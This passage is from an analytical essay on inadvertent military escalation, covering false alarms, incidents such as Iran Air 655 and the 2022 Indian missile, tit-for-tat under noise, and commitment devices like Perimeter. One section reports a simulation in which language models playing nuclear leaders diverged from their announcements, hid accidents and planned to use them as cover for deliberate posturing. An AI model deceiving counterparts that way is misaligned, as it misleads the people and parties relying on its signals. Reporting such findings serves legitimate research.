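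Military writers usually classify escalation by what the escalating side intended. A 2025 paper from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, calls escalation deliberate when a state means to escalate, inadvertent when it did not foresee that its actions would have that effect, and accidental when it results from mistaken or unauthorised acts. By these definitions, B's swerve would be inadvertent and A's reply to the sunlight accidental. Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, doubts that such categories stay separate. A government that deliberately launches weapons because of a false or manipulated warning has chosen to escalate, but would not have done so had it known the facts. He also describes a third party attacking a state's nuclear command network under a false flag, which leads the victim to believe that a rival is preparing to strike.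 That case involves opposed interests, but not necessarily between the two states that end up fighting.

The possibility of deception also does harm when nobody is deceiving, because it makes honest signals less useful. Suppose an aircraft sends a civilian identification code as it approaches one of A's ships in a crisis. A's sensor has raised an alarm, and the chance of attack is 91 per cent before A accounts for the code. If airliners always send the code and only one attacker in a hundred would, the code lowers the chance to 9 per cent, and A holds fire. If half of all attackers would fake the code, it lowers the chance only to 83 per cent, and A fires. The aircraft may be an airliner in both cases, but in the second A has too little reason to believe its crew's honest signal.

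Camouflage has a similar effect on sensors. If B learns to hide launches behind flares that look like sunlight, A's engineers can no longer let the software dismiss such flashes. Suppose they have to accept ten times as many false alarms to keep catching 99.9 per cent of attacks. In the crisis, an alarm would then be real only half the time, which is still enough to make A fire. If A next mistook real sunlight for a launch, the error would be honest, but B's camouflage would have made it more likely.

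States also sometimes keep their own limits vague. B may refuse to say which movements its craft treat as hostile, because publishing the limit would let A know exactly how close it could safely come. The vagueness may keep A further away, but it also means that A can cross the limit without knowing it exists. If both states wanted only to avoid a collision, neither would have a reason to keep the limit secret.

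### Four incidents

Four real incidents show how much the expectations of the people involved mattered. None was a flash war, because in each, people on at least one side decided what to do next.

| Incident | What was in doubt | Part played by automation | Expectation beforehand | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet false alarm, 1983 | Sunlight that looked like missile launches | Satellite system raised the alarm; an officer judged it | Severe tension with the United States | The officer called it false |
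| Iran Air 655, 1988 | An airliner that looked like a fighter | Radar tracked the aircraft; the crew identified it and fired | Attack, in the middle of a gun battle | 290 people died, but no wider war followed |
| British Tornado, 2003 | An allied aircraft that looked like a missile | System classified the target; the crew fired | Attack by Iraqi missiles | Two people died; the allies investigated |
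| Indian missile, 2022 | Whether India had meant to launch it | Missile launched by accident during maintenance | No attack | Pakistan protested and did not strike |

The shooting down of the Tornado, which Maas counts as a normal accident between allies, seems at first to show that misread signals are honest errors. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the aircraft was descending towards its base in Kuwait when an American Patriot battery's radar displayed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading straight for the battery. The battery queried the aircraft's identification transponder, which should answer friendly forces automatically, and got no reply. The transponder had probably lost power, and the cockpit might not have shown the fault.

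Other things had gone wrong before that night. The Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were broad, based on the many types in the world instead of those Iraq was likely to have. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on recognising false alarms. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

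This account differs from Hammond and colleagues' description of operators who failed to override an automatic system. According to the Ministry of Defence, the crew launched the missile themselves, following their rules for self-defence.

The war with Iraq had led the crew to expect an attack, which made them ready to fire at another state's aircraft. The computer's general-purpose criteria had the same effect as a high prior probability of attack. The case shows that a false reading can lead to a strike between parties who have no quarrel. It does not show that this can happen between parties who expect no attack from anyone.

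The incident also shows why such an error can end after one shot. The other Tornado in the pair had no standing instruction to destroy American batteries, and neither government suspected the other of acting deliberately. British and American investigators shared what they knew, and the British inquiry had access to witnesses from both countries. Rivals would find it harder to share their records, since these might show how to defeat their weapons.

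Fifteen years earlier, the cruiser USS Vincennes had shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) found that the ship's automated Aegis system had provided accurate data and had never been able to identify types of aircraft. This contradicts an article in The Forge, an Australian military publication, which treats the shootdown as a machine error in which Aegis mistook the airliner for a fighter. According to the *Investigation*, a member of the crew announced that the contact was an F-14 fighter after reading a military identification code, which may have come from another aircraft. Others later believed that the airliner was descending towards the ship, although it was climbing. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* adds that they also mistook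 its speed for a fighter's.

The crew had reasons to expect an attack. The Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats at the time. Intelligence had warned of an unusual assault around the Fourth of July weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14s to the joint civilian and military airfield where the airliner took off. After an earlier attack on another American ship, the rules of engagement made clear that commanders did not have to wait for the other side to shoot first. The captain had less than five minutes to decide whether to fire after learning of the contact.

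Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued in his endorsement of the inquiry that the mistaken F-14 label had probably made no difference. Without that label, the contact would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile", and the ship's crew would have treated it the same way. He gave little weight to signs that the aircraft was civilian, because an attacker could send a civilian code or hide in a civilian air corridor. This was a real case of the faked-code problem, because the possibility of deception weakened the evidence that the aircraft was civilian, even though the airliner's crew was deceiving nobody.

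Crowe meant this as a defence of the captain, and the Navy had an interest in believing it. If he was right, though, his argument supports those who blame rivalry, because it implies that the crew's expectations would have led to the shot even without their most conspicuous error. He was less certain about the false report of a descent. He thought it unlikely to have been decisive, but said that nobody could know how it had affected the captain's decision.

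Iran did not accept that the shooting was an error. Its leader, Ayatollah Khomeini, called it a "barbaric massacre", according to The Forge. The American explanation was also harder to believe because Crowe had first said that the aircraft was diving, flying faster than 500 miles per hour and outside its normal air corridor. The inquiry contradicted him on all three points, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. His statements may also have been honest errors, but they all made the airliner look more threatening, and Iran could not check what American officers had believed.

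Even so, the shooting did not start a wider war. The United States apologised and offered compensation to the victims' families, and Iran was about to begin a ceasefire with Iraq when the inquiry appeared, as the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported. A government can believe that an attack was deliberate and still decide that it has more to lose by retaliating, but a craft that retaliates by a fixed rule can't make that decision.

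The Soviet false alarm of 1983 complicates the argument from expectations. Tension was very high because Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner a few weeks earlier, and the satellite warning system reported five missiles on their way from the United States. A simple version of the argument implies that an alarm during such a crisis should have been convincing. Petrov, the officer on watch, judged it false, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles and ground radar had not confirmed the launches.

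Petrov's reasoning fits Bayes' rule if the calculation includes the number of missiles the alarm reported. If only one real attack in a hundred would begin with so few missiles, while false alarms typically show only a few, the chance of attack falls from 91 to 9 per cent. The software had counted launches, and Petrov considered what sort of attack would begin with so few. SIPRI cites his decision as evidence for human judgment. It considers AI much better at puzzles, such as where a missile will land, than at mysteries, such as what a government intends. Petrov also had longer than two seconds to decide, and calling the alarm false did not leave his country defenceless, since it had other nuclear forces.

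The Indian missile case is different because Pakistan's radar reading was accurate. On 9 March 2022, India accidentally launched a cruise missile that crashed in Pakistan. It carried no warhead and killed nobody. Pakistan announced the intrusion on 10 March, and on 11 March India said publicly that a technical malfunction during routine maintenance had caused the launch. Pakistan demanded a joint investigation and complained that India had not told it at once, but it did not fire back.

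Like B at second 2 of the patrol example, Pakistan had correctly detected a launch but still had to judge whether it was deliberate. Suppose the chance of an accidental launch on any given day is 1 in 10,000. If the chance of a deliberate attack that day is 1 in a million, a detected launch has about a 1 per cent chance of being deliberate. If the chance of an attack is 1 in 100, that rises to about 99 per cent. India and Pakistan were long-standing rivals, but they were not in a crisis that week, and a single missile without a warhead made little sense as the start of a war. If the missile had landed in February 2019, when the two countries were bombing each other's territory, Pakistan might well have judged it deliberate.

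These incidents support the view that expectations affect how people respond to a doubtful signal, though four well-known cases are a poor sample. They also show that the expectation need not come from the party that gets hit, and that a person with enough time can resist it.

### Accidents in a simulated nuclear crisis

Experimenters can cause accidents on purpose and record how each side explains them, which historians can't do. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers loosely based on the early Cold War. Each pair of models played six matches and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 matches and 329 turns.

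Each turn, both models first assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. Each then announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 available actions ran from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Neither model saw the other's choice before making its own, but each later saw how the opponent's action compared with its announcement.

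Accidents could happen whenever a model chose an action at the nuclear level, which included threats and alerts as well as strikes. The chance was 5, 10 or 15 per cent, depending on the risk of miscalculation the model had estimated. In an accident, the program replaced the chosen action with one that was one to three steps more severe. It disclosed the accident to the affected model but showed the opponent only the resulting action.

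Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 matches and affected 46 turns. No model ever told its opponent that an escalation was unintended, although the prompts raised that option. India, by contrast, explained its missile launch after two days.

Some models planned to exploit the confusion instead. Claude reasoned that an accident "may provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing", since the opponent might see both moves as parts of one strategy. Gemini, playing against itself, expected an accident to make it look more reckless than it was and decided to use that reputation to secure its gains. Although the accidents were not meant to deceive, they became useful for deception because the other side could not tell that they were accidents.

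Opponents usually mistook accidents for deliberate moves. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 concluded that Claude consistently tended to escalate and that its announcements were unreliable. Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, the habit of attributing others' behavior to their character when circumstances caused it.

That criticism of the models may be too harsh. Claude kept to its announcements 84 per cent of the time at low levels of escalation, but at higher levels it exceeded them in 60 to 70 per cent of cases. Accidents affected at most 15 per cent of nuclear-level actions, so most of the times Claude exceeded its announcements were deliberate. Gemini's actions matched its announcements only half the time. An opponent that saw either model exceed an announcement would usually have been right to suspect intent. Opponents misread the accidents because the models misled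 each other so often. In this simulation at least, rivalry was a large part of why honest errors looked hostile.

According to Payne's main text, two accidents led to full nuclear war. Both times, GPT-5.2 had chosen a severe but lesser nuclear option, and the program raised it to the maximum. GPT-5.2 had described one of the strikes it chose as "strictly limited to military targets". Several of the paper's notes instead say that GPT-5.2 chose full nuclear war itself. The main text says that Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war once.

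In one scenario, players received a warning that an opponent was about to launch a massive nuclear attack and that whoever struck first would probably survive. In one match, Gemini chose full nuclear war by the fourth turn. In another, Claude opened by returning its forces to their starting positions, on the grounds that the intelligence was too uncertain and that acting on it might set off the attack. Players can therefore estimate the danger differently after the same warning, depending on how far they trust it.

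The results are weak evidence of how often real systems would behave like this. Payne acknowledges that twenty-one matches are too few for firm statistics, and he expected newer versions to replace the models soon. The design also encouraged deception by separating announcements from actions, describing one of the leaders as cunning and unpredictable, and scoring the matches by territory that one side could gain only at the other's expense. A model that admitted an accident would have given up a reputation that might help it win, and peace offered no shared benefit like the one in the base payoffs. No group of matches required disclosure, so nobody knows whether an opponent would have believed an admission. By Fearon's reasoning about private information, the opponent would have had reason to doubt it, because a deliberate attacker could say the same thing.

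In the simulation, accidents could occur only after a player had chosen a nuclear-level action, so every accident happened in an advanced crisis between declared rivals. This is the largest gap in its evidence about states that expect no attack. A fairer test would inject the same accidents into matches between states on good terms and compare the replies. Until someone runs that test, India's accidental missile launch is closer to it than anything in the simulation.

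## How retaliation rules turn one error into a spiral

When India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan in 2022, the accident led to no further harm because people in Pakistan decided how to respond. A retaliation rule is a standing instruction that sets a system's response to a hostile act before anyone can know whether the act was a mistake.

The best-known retaliation rule is tit-for-tat, which cooperates on its first move and then copies the other player's previous move. It won a computer tournament of the repeated prisoner's dilemma that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran in the late 1970s. In *The Complexity of Cooperation* (1997), Axelrod admitted that the tournament had not really dealt with mistakes and that tit-for-tat does badly when they occur.

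### One error, round by round

In the usual version of the game, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose two tit-for-tat players, A and B, cooperate in round 1, and then A defects by accident in round 2.

| Round | A | B | Points for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3, 3 |
| 2 | Defects by mistake | Cooperates | 5, 0 |
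| 3 | Cooperates, copying B | Defects, copying A | 0, 5 |
| 4 | Defects, copying B | Cooperates, copying A | 5, 0 |
| 5 | Cooperates, copying B | Defects, copying A | 0, 5 |

From round 3 onward both players follow their rules correctly, and the retaliation never ends. The patrol craft do the same, with rounds of two seconds. (The payoff table for the two states counts the whole exchange as a single outcome in which both strike.)

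Only another error can break the alternation. Suppose it is A's turn to defect and B's to cooperate. If A cooperates by mistake, both cooperate and continue to do so. If B defects by mistake, both defect, and each keeps copying the other's defection. These errors are equally likely. A further error would end the mutual defection but return the players to alternating retaliation.

In the long run, the pair spends a quarter of its rounds in mutual cooperation, a quarter in mutual defection and half in alternation. Each player therefore cooperates only half the time and earns an average of

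(3 + 5 + 0 + 1) / 4 = 2.25

points a round instead of 3. Two players who tossed a coin before every move would do equally well.

Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that the damage occurs however rare the errors are. If one move in a thousand goes wrong, the pair makes an error about once every 500 rounds. Rarer errors only make each phase last longer, although a short encounter may end before any error occurs.

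### Generosity and contrition

Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested two ways to repair the rule. Generous tit-for-tat leaves some defections unpunished, and in their version it cooperated 10 per cent of the time when it would otherwise have defected. Contrite tit-for-tat cooperates even after the other player retaliates, if its own accidental defection caused the retaliation. They also tested an unrelated rule, Pavlov, which repeats its last move after a good result and switches after a bad one. Pavlov had beaten tit-for-tat in an earlier simulation with errors.

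Generous tit-for-tat, contrite tit-for-tat and Pavlov each played against the 63 programs from the second round of Axelrod's tournament. The games averaged 151 moves, and on every move there was a 1 per cent chance that a program would do the opposite of what it had chosen. Generous tit-for-tat scored higher than all 63 programs, and only five scored higher than contrite tit-for-tat. Pavlov scored lower than 55 of them. One weakness is that Pavlov goes back to cooperating after both players defect, so a player who always defects can exploit it every other round.

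In a second test, the more successful programs took a larger share of the population in each of 2,000 generations, and contrite tit-for-tat ended up with 97 per cent. Wu and Axelrod explain the difference by which errors each strategy can correct. Generosity can stop an echo no matter who started it, which helps against programs written without errors in mind. Contrition corrects only a player's own errors, but that is enough once the other players correct theirs.

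Contrition would not have helped in the patrol example. A program in the tournament could detect when its own move had come out wrong, but A's craft carries out its commands correctly, and the mistake is in how its software interprets B's actions. Contrite software would therefore classify A's first shot as a justified reply and B's answer as a fresh attack, and fire again. Contrition would suit an event like India's launch, where the side at fault knew what it had done. A's engineers could make contrition more useful by having the software check whether the supposed missile ever arrived, and hold fire if it did not.

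Generosity works even when nobody knows who made the error. Suppose each side's craft randomly leave one in three of the other's shots unanswered. A's first shot is then followed by two more on average, and the exchange has about a 1 in 130,000 chance of reaching thirty shots. If they leave only one in ten unanswered, the first shot is followed by nine more on average, and the chance of reaching thirty is about 5 per cent.

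More generosity stops an echo sooner, but it also gives the other side more reason to attack on purpose. With the usual payoffs, a player who defects once against a cooperating partner gains 5 − 3 = 2 points. If it then goes back to cooperating and the partner retaliates, it gets 0 instead of 3. Let *f* be the chance that the partner forgives. A single defection is not worth making as long as

3(1 − *f*) ≥ 2,

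which means that *f* can be at most one-third. (Defecting all the time pays only if *f* is above one-half, so one-third is the stricter limit.) Two players who each forgive one defection in three would average about 2.97 points a round if 1 per cent of their moves went wrong.

Axelrod saw what happens without such a limit when he had an American and a Soviet specialist play the game in front of an audience in 1988. Each move had a one in six chance of coming out wrong, and neither player could tell whether the other's moves were intended. The Soviet player, Sergei Blagovolin, put most of the American defections down to accident. The American, Catherine Kelleher, had expected this, and five of her six defections in nine moves were deliberate. She won by 25 points to 15. But Axelrod calculated that with the same accidents, two contrite tit-for-tat players would have scored 27 and 22, so even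 Kelleher would have gained from more restraint. One game between two people proves very little, but it shows how a player can pass off deliberate defections as accidents.

Later work has not removed the trade-off. Au and Nau (2006), in *Is it Accidental or Intentional?*, studied Blagovolin's problem of telling accidental defections from deliberate ones. A program that could do this reliably could forgive only the accidental ones, but a rival would then have a reason to make its deliberate attacks look accidental. Timmermans (2021), in *Unbeatable cooperative strategies under noise*, found that the rules that do best among copies of themselves despite errors are generally the most forgiving, but also easier to exploit. Changing the payoffs to favour cooperation made it easier to find rules that resist exploitation.

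### The size and speed of replies

Tit-for-tat always matches the size of the provocation. In an earlier book, *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod had suggested making each reply slightly smaller.

If each reply does 1.2 times as much damage as the blow it answers, the second reply does 1.44 times as much damage as the original blow, and the twentieth does about 38 times as much. If each reply does only 0.8 times as much damage as the blow it answers, the exchange dies out. The twentieth reply does about 1 per cent of the damage of the original blow, and the total damage never exceeds five times that of the original blow.

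The table shows how much damage the two sides would do before A's supervisor could act at second 60, counting the first shot as 1.

| Size of each reply compared with the blow it answers | A shot every 10 seconds (6 shots) | A shot every 2 seconds (30 shots) | A shot every second (60 shots) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.7 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 1.0 | 6 | 30 | 60 |
| 1.2 | 9.9 | 1,182 | about 282,000 |

The last figure is unrealistic, since the craft would run out of missiles long before then. But the rows show different kinds of exchange, while the columns show only how far each one has gone when a person can stop it. Faster craft do more damage before the supervisor can act, and vastly more if replies are growing. Speed doesn't itself determine whether replies grow, but it could have an indirect effect if a craft with two seconds to respond has no time to assess the damage and therefore fires everything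 it has.

Whether the exchange grows or dies out depends on how both sides reply. If A's replies are 0.8 times the blow received and B's are 1.2 times, each full cycle multiplies the damage by 0.96, and the exchange slowly dies out. If B's are 1.3 times, each cycle multiplies the damage by 1.04, and the exchange grows. Measurement errors can also cause escalation. Suppose both governments order their craft to return only 90 per cent of the damage they receive, but the sensors on both sides overestimate that damage by a third. Each reply is then 1.2 times the blow it answers, so the exchange grows despite the orders.

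Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, worked out a similar condition for arms races in the 1930s. In his model, *x* and *y* are the armaments of two states, and they change at the rates

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*.

The numbers *k* and *l* measure how strongly each state reacts to the other's weapons, *a* and *b* measure how strongly the cost of its own weapons restrains it, and *g* and *h* represent its standing grievances. Armaments level off if *ab* is greater than *kl*, but can grow without limit if *kl* is greater.

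If B's armaments stay fixed and A has no grievance, A's armaments will settle at *k*/*a* times B's. This ratio corresponds to the size of A's reply in the patrol craft example, and *l*/*b* corresponds to the size of B's. Like the exchange of fire, the arms race is stable when the two ratios multiply to less than 1.

Grievances do not appear in the condition. They affect the level at which a stable race settles, but states with serious grievances may reach a steady level, and states with hardly any may race out of control. Speed does not affect whether the condition is met either, because if both states did everything ten times as fast, *kl* and *ab* would both be a hundred times as large, and whichever was larger would still be larger.

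Richardson said his equations described what people would do if they did not stop to think. This seriously limits them as a theory of governments, which sometimes do stop to think, but it matters less for craft that follow fixed rules.

### A wargame with autonomous systems

RAND, an American research organisation, studied this kind of escalation with a wargame in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020). The players played through a future crisis in East Asia in which China, the United States and American allies such as Japan and South Korea had many autonomous systems. Wong and colleagues report that the speed of these systems led to inadvertent escalation. They also found that players signalled resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had.

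A 2020 article from Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation retells the game move by move. It began when China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States launched a cyber attack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from its AI decision-support system, but this had little effect because the carrier was not very modern. Japan and the United States then held exercises around the Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy, while China only watched.

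On its AI's advice, China next sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The American side could not see the point, and the blockade failed. China then turned to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their unmanned aircraft. The two allies responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths. China fired missiles at both fleets around the islands, causing damage and casualties, and declared victory when the fleets withdrew. The American side said it would have considered attacking China's carriers if the game had continued.

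Nearly every response was larger than the action that prompted it, so the game looks like the bottom row of the table. But the moves had little to do with reaction times. Japan and the United States sank the submarine after their human players judged that, over a series of provocations, China's conduct had become unacceptable. The article puts more weight on the confusion over the blockade and on how readily players attacked uncrewed vehicles.

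RAND's explanation is based on how each side divided roles between humans and machines. Japan and the United States mostly had humans make decisions and sent machines into danger, while China relied more on machines for decisions and had more people in the line of fire. RAND considers the first arrangement less likely to escalate, because losing a machine gives its owner less reason to retaliate. This makes sense for the size of each reply, but the cargo ship shows a drawback. Unmanned targets may encourage more attacks, because the attacker expects to get away with them. The first arrangement also let China keep the initiative.

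One game can show that a sequence of moves is possible and reveal dangers its designers had not thought of. An essay in the defence magazine War on the Rocks similarly argues that a game played once or twice is valuable partly for how its players reach their decisions. But one game can't show how likely the sequence is. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's article points out that results depend on the participants, and RAND recommended further games. To establish that speed caused the escalation, RAND would have needed to repeat the crisis with slower systems and compare the results.

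*Algorithmic Stability*, a study by the Washington research institute CSIS, came closer to that design by running a series of games as an experiment. It found that the balance of AI capabilities between the two sides was unlikely to affect players' estimates of the risk of escalation. This doesn't contradict RAND's finding, because players can misjudge risk and the balance of capabilities is different from the speed of a system, but it is a reason not to generalise from RAND's single game.

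### What a spiral reveals about its cause

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, which proposes automatic pauses for military AI, compares such escalation to a prisoner's dilemma. A system designed to win battles may treat escalation as the best immediate move. Some systems may reason this way, but the spiral itself would not be evidence that they do.

Tit-for-tat does not depend on payoffs, so after an error, two craft that follow it will fire the same sequence of shots whether their states are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. An investigator with a complete record of the shots could not tell which game the states were in. With occasional errors, each state's long-run average would be −4.25 a round under the base payoffs, where a lone striker loses 1, but −3.75 if the lone striker gained 1 instead.

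But the states would have had different reasons for adopting the rule. In the prisoner's dilemma, a state needs the threat of retaliation to deter its rival. In the stag hunt, the rule is useful mainly because returning fire reduces the state's losses if its rival strikes anyway, out of fear or by mistake.

Aims matter more when the players choose each move. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI players act for two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. The players avoided war when they set their own goals, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only after that side was told to resolve the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they can't rule out other explanations. If the result holds up, it would support treating escalation as conflict when systems choose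 their own moves, but it wouldn't apply to craft that fire under a fixed rule.

A better clue to the cause of a spiral may be whether the governments had been willing to adopt a more forgiving rule. Suppose A's engineers propose to leave one apparent attack in ten unanswered, and A's government refuses because B might exploit this. Under the base payoffs, B loses 1 by striking alone, so it has nothing to exploit. In general, if B strikes once and then holds, it has a nine in ten chance of losing 10 to a reply, an average loss of 9, so it would have to gain more than 9 from the first strike to benefit. A government that sincerely refuses for this reason must believe that B gains almost as much from an unanswered strike as A loses, which is close to regarding the rivalry as zero-sum.

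If B gained only 1 from a lone strike, A could leave six strikes in seven unanswered before B would gain from attacking constantly. So fear of exploitation is a poor reason to reject a small amount of forgiveness in either version of the patrol example.

A has a better reason to refuse forgiveness if it might not survive the strike it forgives. The case for forgiveness assumes that the two sides will keep meeting and that A will still be able to punish B later. If one salvo could destroy A's fleet, A might insist on answering every apparent attack even if it only wanted B to leave it alone. Refusal is stronger evidence of conflicting aims when a government's forces could take a hit and still fight. Even then, the government may never have considered errors, or may have left the retaliation settings to a commander whose interests differ from its own.

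A government's public statements about its rules are weaker evidence. If A's craft let a shot pass, B's craft will have nothing to answer, so forgiveness can stop an exchange even if B doesn't know about it. A could therefore announce that it will answer every attack, to deter B, and still program some forgiveness into its craft. Outsiders would need to see the software to know whether A had refused to include any.

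Fear of exploitation would be a weaker reason to refuse contrition, because contrite software gives way only after its own side's mistake, so B could not exploit it just by attacking. A would lose 10 instead of 6 by leaving B's reply unanswered, but it would gain a chance to end the fighting. If A's government knew that its craft had fired by mistake and still ordered them to answer B's reply, it might believe that B had begun to attack in earnest, or that the mistake had given A an advantage worth keeping.

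## What happens when threats cannot be called off

A state can usually suspend a retaliation rule once someone has had time to check the evidence, but it sometimes gains by giving up that power. A rival that knows the state would rather back down than fight can safely coerce it. The state may therefore want a commitment device, an arrangement that makes a threat or promise hard or impossible to take back. But the device will also carry out the threat after a false alarm.

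### Chicken between A and B

In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) illustrate the advantage of a threat that cannot be called off with Schelling's version of the game of chicken. Two drivers speed towards each other, and whoever swerves loses. One throws his steering wheel out of the car. The other sees that only he can now prevent a crash, so he swerves.

Changing three of the base payoffs turns the patrol example into a game of chicken. Suppose A and B both claim a fishing ground. A state that strikes alone now gains 1 because it takes the ground, and the other state loses 6. If both strike, each loses 10 because the fighting spreads to their other forces.

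| | B holds fire | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds fire** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −6, B: +1 |
| **A strikes** | A: +1, B: −6 | A: −10, B: −10 |

Each state now does better to strike if it expects the other to hold, and to hold if it expects the other to strike. The game therefore has two pure equilibria, in which neither state leaves its choice to chance. Either A strikes and B holds, or B strikes and A holds. Each state prefers the equilibrium in which it strikes.

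There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which both states choose at random. Let *q* be the chance that B strikes. A gets −6*q* on average by holding and (1 − *q*) − 10*q* by striking. These are equal when

−6*q* = 1 − 11*q*,

which gives *q* = 0.2. If each state strikes one time in five, both strike 4 per cent of the time, exactly one strikes 32 per cent of the time, and each loses an average of 1.2.

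A can do better than this if it sets its craft to strike, gives up the power to recall them, and proves this to B before B decides. B's best reply is then to hold and lose 6. But B can reason the same way, and if each state makes this commitment without seeing the other's, both strike and each loses 10. This can happen even if neither is reckless. If each thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the other will strike, it expects to lose 0.1 by striking and 0.6 by holding, so striking looks better to both.

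### Why this case is the hardest to label

Hammond and colleagues would call the double strike a conflict, since the states' interests partly clash and both would have been better off holding fire. But if A strikes and B gives way, their definition does not count the outcome as a conflict, even though A has attacked B for its own gain. No other outcome is better for A, so this one lies on the Pareto frontier. Under the base payoffs, a lone strike did count as a conflict, because the striker lost by it.

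Clifton attributes the double strike to miscoordination, the kind he and DiGiovanni call a bargaining problem. In one of his examples, both players in a game of chicken drive straight on because each is confident enough that the other will swerve.

Miscoordination and conflict are both necessary for the disaster. In chicken, each state strikes because it wrongly expects the other to hold and wants to take advantage of that restraint. This differs from the prisoner's dilemma, where nobody has to be mistaken, and the stag hunt, where nobody gains by exploiting the other. Correcting A's belief in time would prevent the double strike and leave A better off, but A would still lose the dispute, losing 6 while B gained 1.

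Hammond and colleagues' looser sense of miscoordination might also apply, as it does to their two self-driving cars. But a state that gives way here loses 6, while a driver who lets another car pass loses only a moment. The more a state loses by giving way, the less the case resembles that of the cars, and the better the word "conflict" fits.

### Retaliation that nobody can stop

Few governments would admit to building a device that attacks no matter what the rival does. A device that only retaliates is easier to justify, and it can deter a strike when the rival would otherwise expect no retaliation. Under the chicken payoffs, A would rather absorb a strike and lose 6 than retaliate and lose 10. B knows this, so it can strike and gain 1. If A installs a device that always retaliates, B would lose 10 by striking, so it holds. Under the base payoffs, A would not need the device because it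 already loses less by retaliating than by absorbing the strike.

Suppose B installs the same device. Neither state now has a reason to attack, but a false alarm on either side makes each of them lose 10. If A's device has a false alarm, it fires at B, and B's device fires back, although B's government would rather have absorbed the shot. If *F* is the chance that either device has a false alarm, each state loses 10*F* on average. This is less than the 1.2 it would lose in the mixed equilibrium as long as *F* is below 12 per cent, so both governments could be right, by their own calculations, to prefer a one in ten chance of disaster.

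An override would let a supervisor stop the device after a false alarm, but she would also want to use it after a real attack, and B might count on that. Hammond and colleagues point out that some commitments may be credible only to the extent that a human cannot intervene, which gives governments more reason to delegate them to machines.

On these payoffs, though, the threat does not have to be certain. Let *r* be the chance that A's device answers an attack. B's average result from striking is

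(1 − *r*) − 10*r* = 1 − 11*r*,

which is negative when *r* is above one in eleven. A device that answered one attack in ten would therefore deter B. If both states had such devices, only 1 per cent of false alarms would lead to both sides striking, and another 9 per cent would lead to a single unanswered strike. Complete irrevocability is more than deterrence needs when the attacker has little to gain. If a lone strike were worth 10 to B, A's device would have to answer more than half the time.

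### What Perimeter did automatically

The closest real example is the Soviet system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. Hammond and colleagues describe it as automatic and largely irrevocable once triggered. Schwartz and Horowitz call it only semi-autonomous because, in their account, launching the missiles still required a person.

According to them, once the system was switched on, it monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether it still had a communications link to the leadership. If the link was down, it treated the leaders as dead and passed the authority to launch to a lower-level official in a protected bunker. These steps were automatic, but people decided when to activate the system and whether to launch.

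If this account is right, the official could have refused. But he would have been in a worse position than Petrov in 1983, because his instruments would have shown a nuclear explosion and he would have had no superior to consult.

Perimeter was also harder to set off by mistake than the patrol craft. It needed signs of an explosion, not of a launch, so sunlight on clouds would not have been enough. If a false explosion reading and a dead link were independent, and each had a one in a thousand chance of occurring in a given period, the chance of both would be one in a million. But they might not be independent, because a large accidental explosion could both confuse the sensors and cut the link.

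Perimeter's guarantee of retaliation could deter an attack on the Soviet leadership only if the other side knew about it. Suppose A installs its device in secret. B still expects A not to retaliate, so it strikes to gain 1. The device retaliates, and each state loses 10. Without the device, A would have lost only 6. To the extent that Moscow kept Perimeter secret, it gave up this deterrent, although Washington had other reasons to fear Soviet retaliation.

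A secret system could still have been useful inside the Soviet Union, because leaders who were sure that their forces would retaliate after their deaths would have had less reason to launch at the first warning. Only the leaders had to believe in the system for it to have this effect. Schwartz and Horowitz write in *Delegating Destruction* (2026) that the system may still be active in some form, and that Russia has made no public commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons.

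### Experiments on automated threats

Schwartz and Horowitz ran three survey experiments in Britain to test whether an automated threat frightens people more than one that a leader controls. They published their hypotheses before collecting the data. In the scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces.

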